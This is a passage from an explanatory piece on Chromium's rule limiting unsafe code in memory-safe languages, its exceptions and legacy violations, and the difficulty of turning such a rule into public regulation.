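Chromium also limits the use of unsafe code within safe languages. The unsafe part must be as small as possible, sit behind a safe interface, and have comments explaining why its safety conditions hold. People must be able to verify it by "simple local reasoning", and experts must review it. On Android, many Java functions are thin wrappers around C++, and Chromium doesn't count those as memory-safe.

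Chromium's security team acknowledges that insisting on the rule has kept developers from shipping features. The rule has exceptions, including a C++ library for matching text patterns that has withstood years of hostile input. Some old code still breaks the rule. Chromium's example is its network software on Windows, which is written in C++, handles untrusted data and does not run in a sandbox by default. The team's priority is to prevent new violations while it reduces the old ones.

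A rule like this would be harder to apply outside one company. Chromium has a security team that can refuse a change, while a regulator would see only the finished product. Makers might claim that their input is trustworthy, so a public version would need a strict test like Chromium's cryptographic proof. Exposure can also change after the code is written. A C library for reading files from a laboratory instrument might later end up in a web server that accepts files from anyone. The company that moves it there is in the best position to notice, and could be required to isolate or replace it. A general-purpose library's authors can't predict its users, so it is safer to assume that its input will be hostile.
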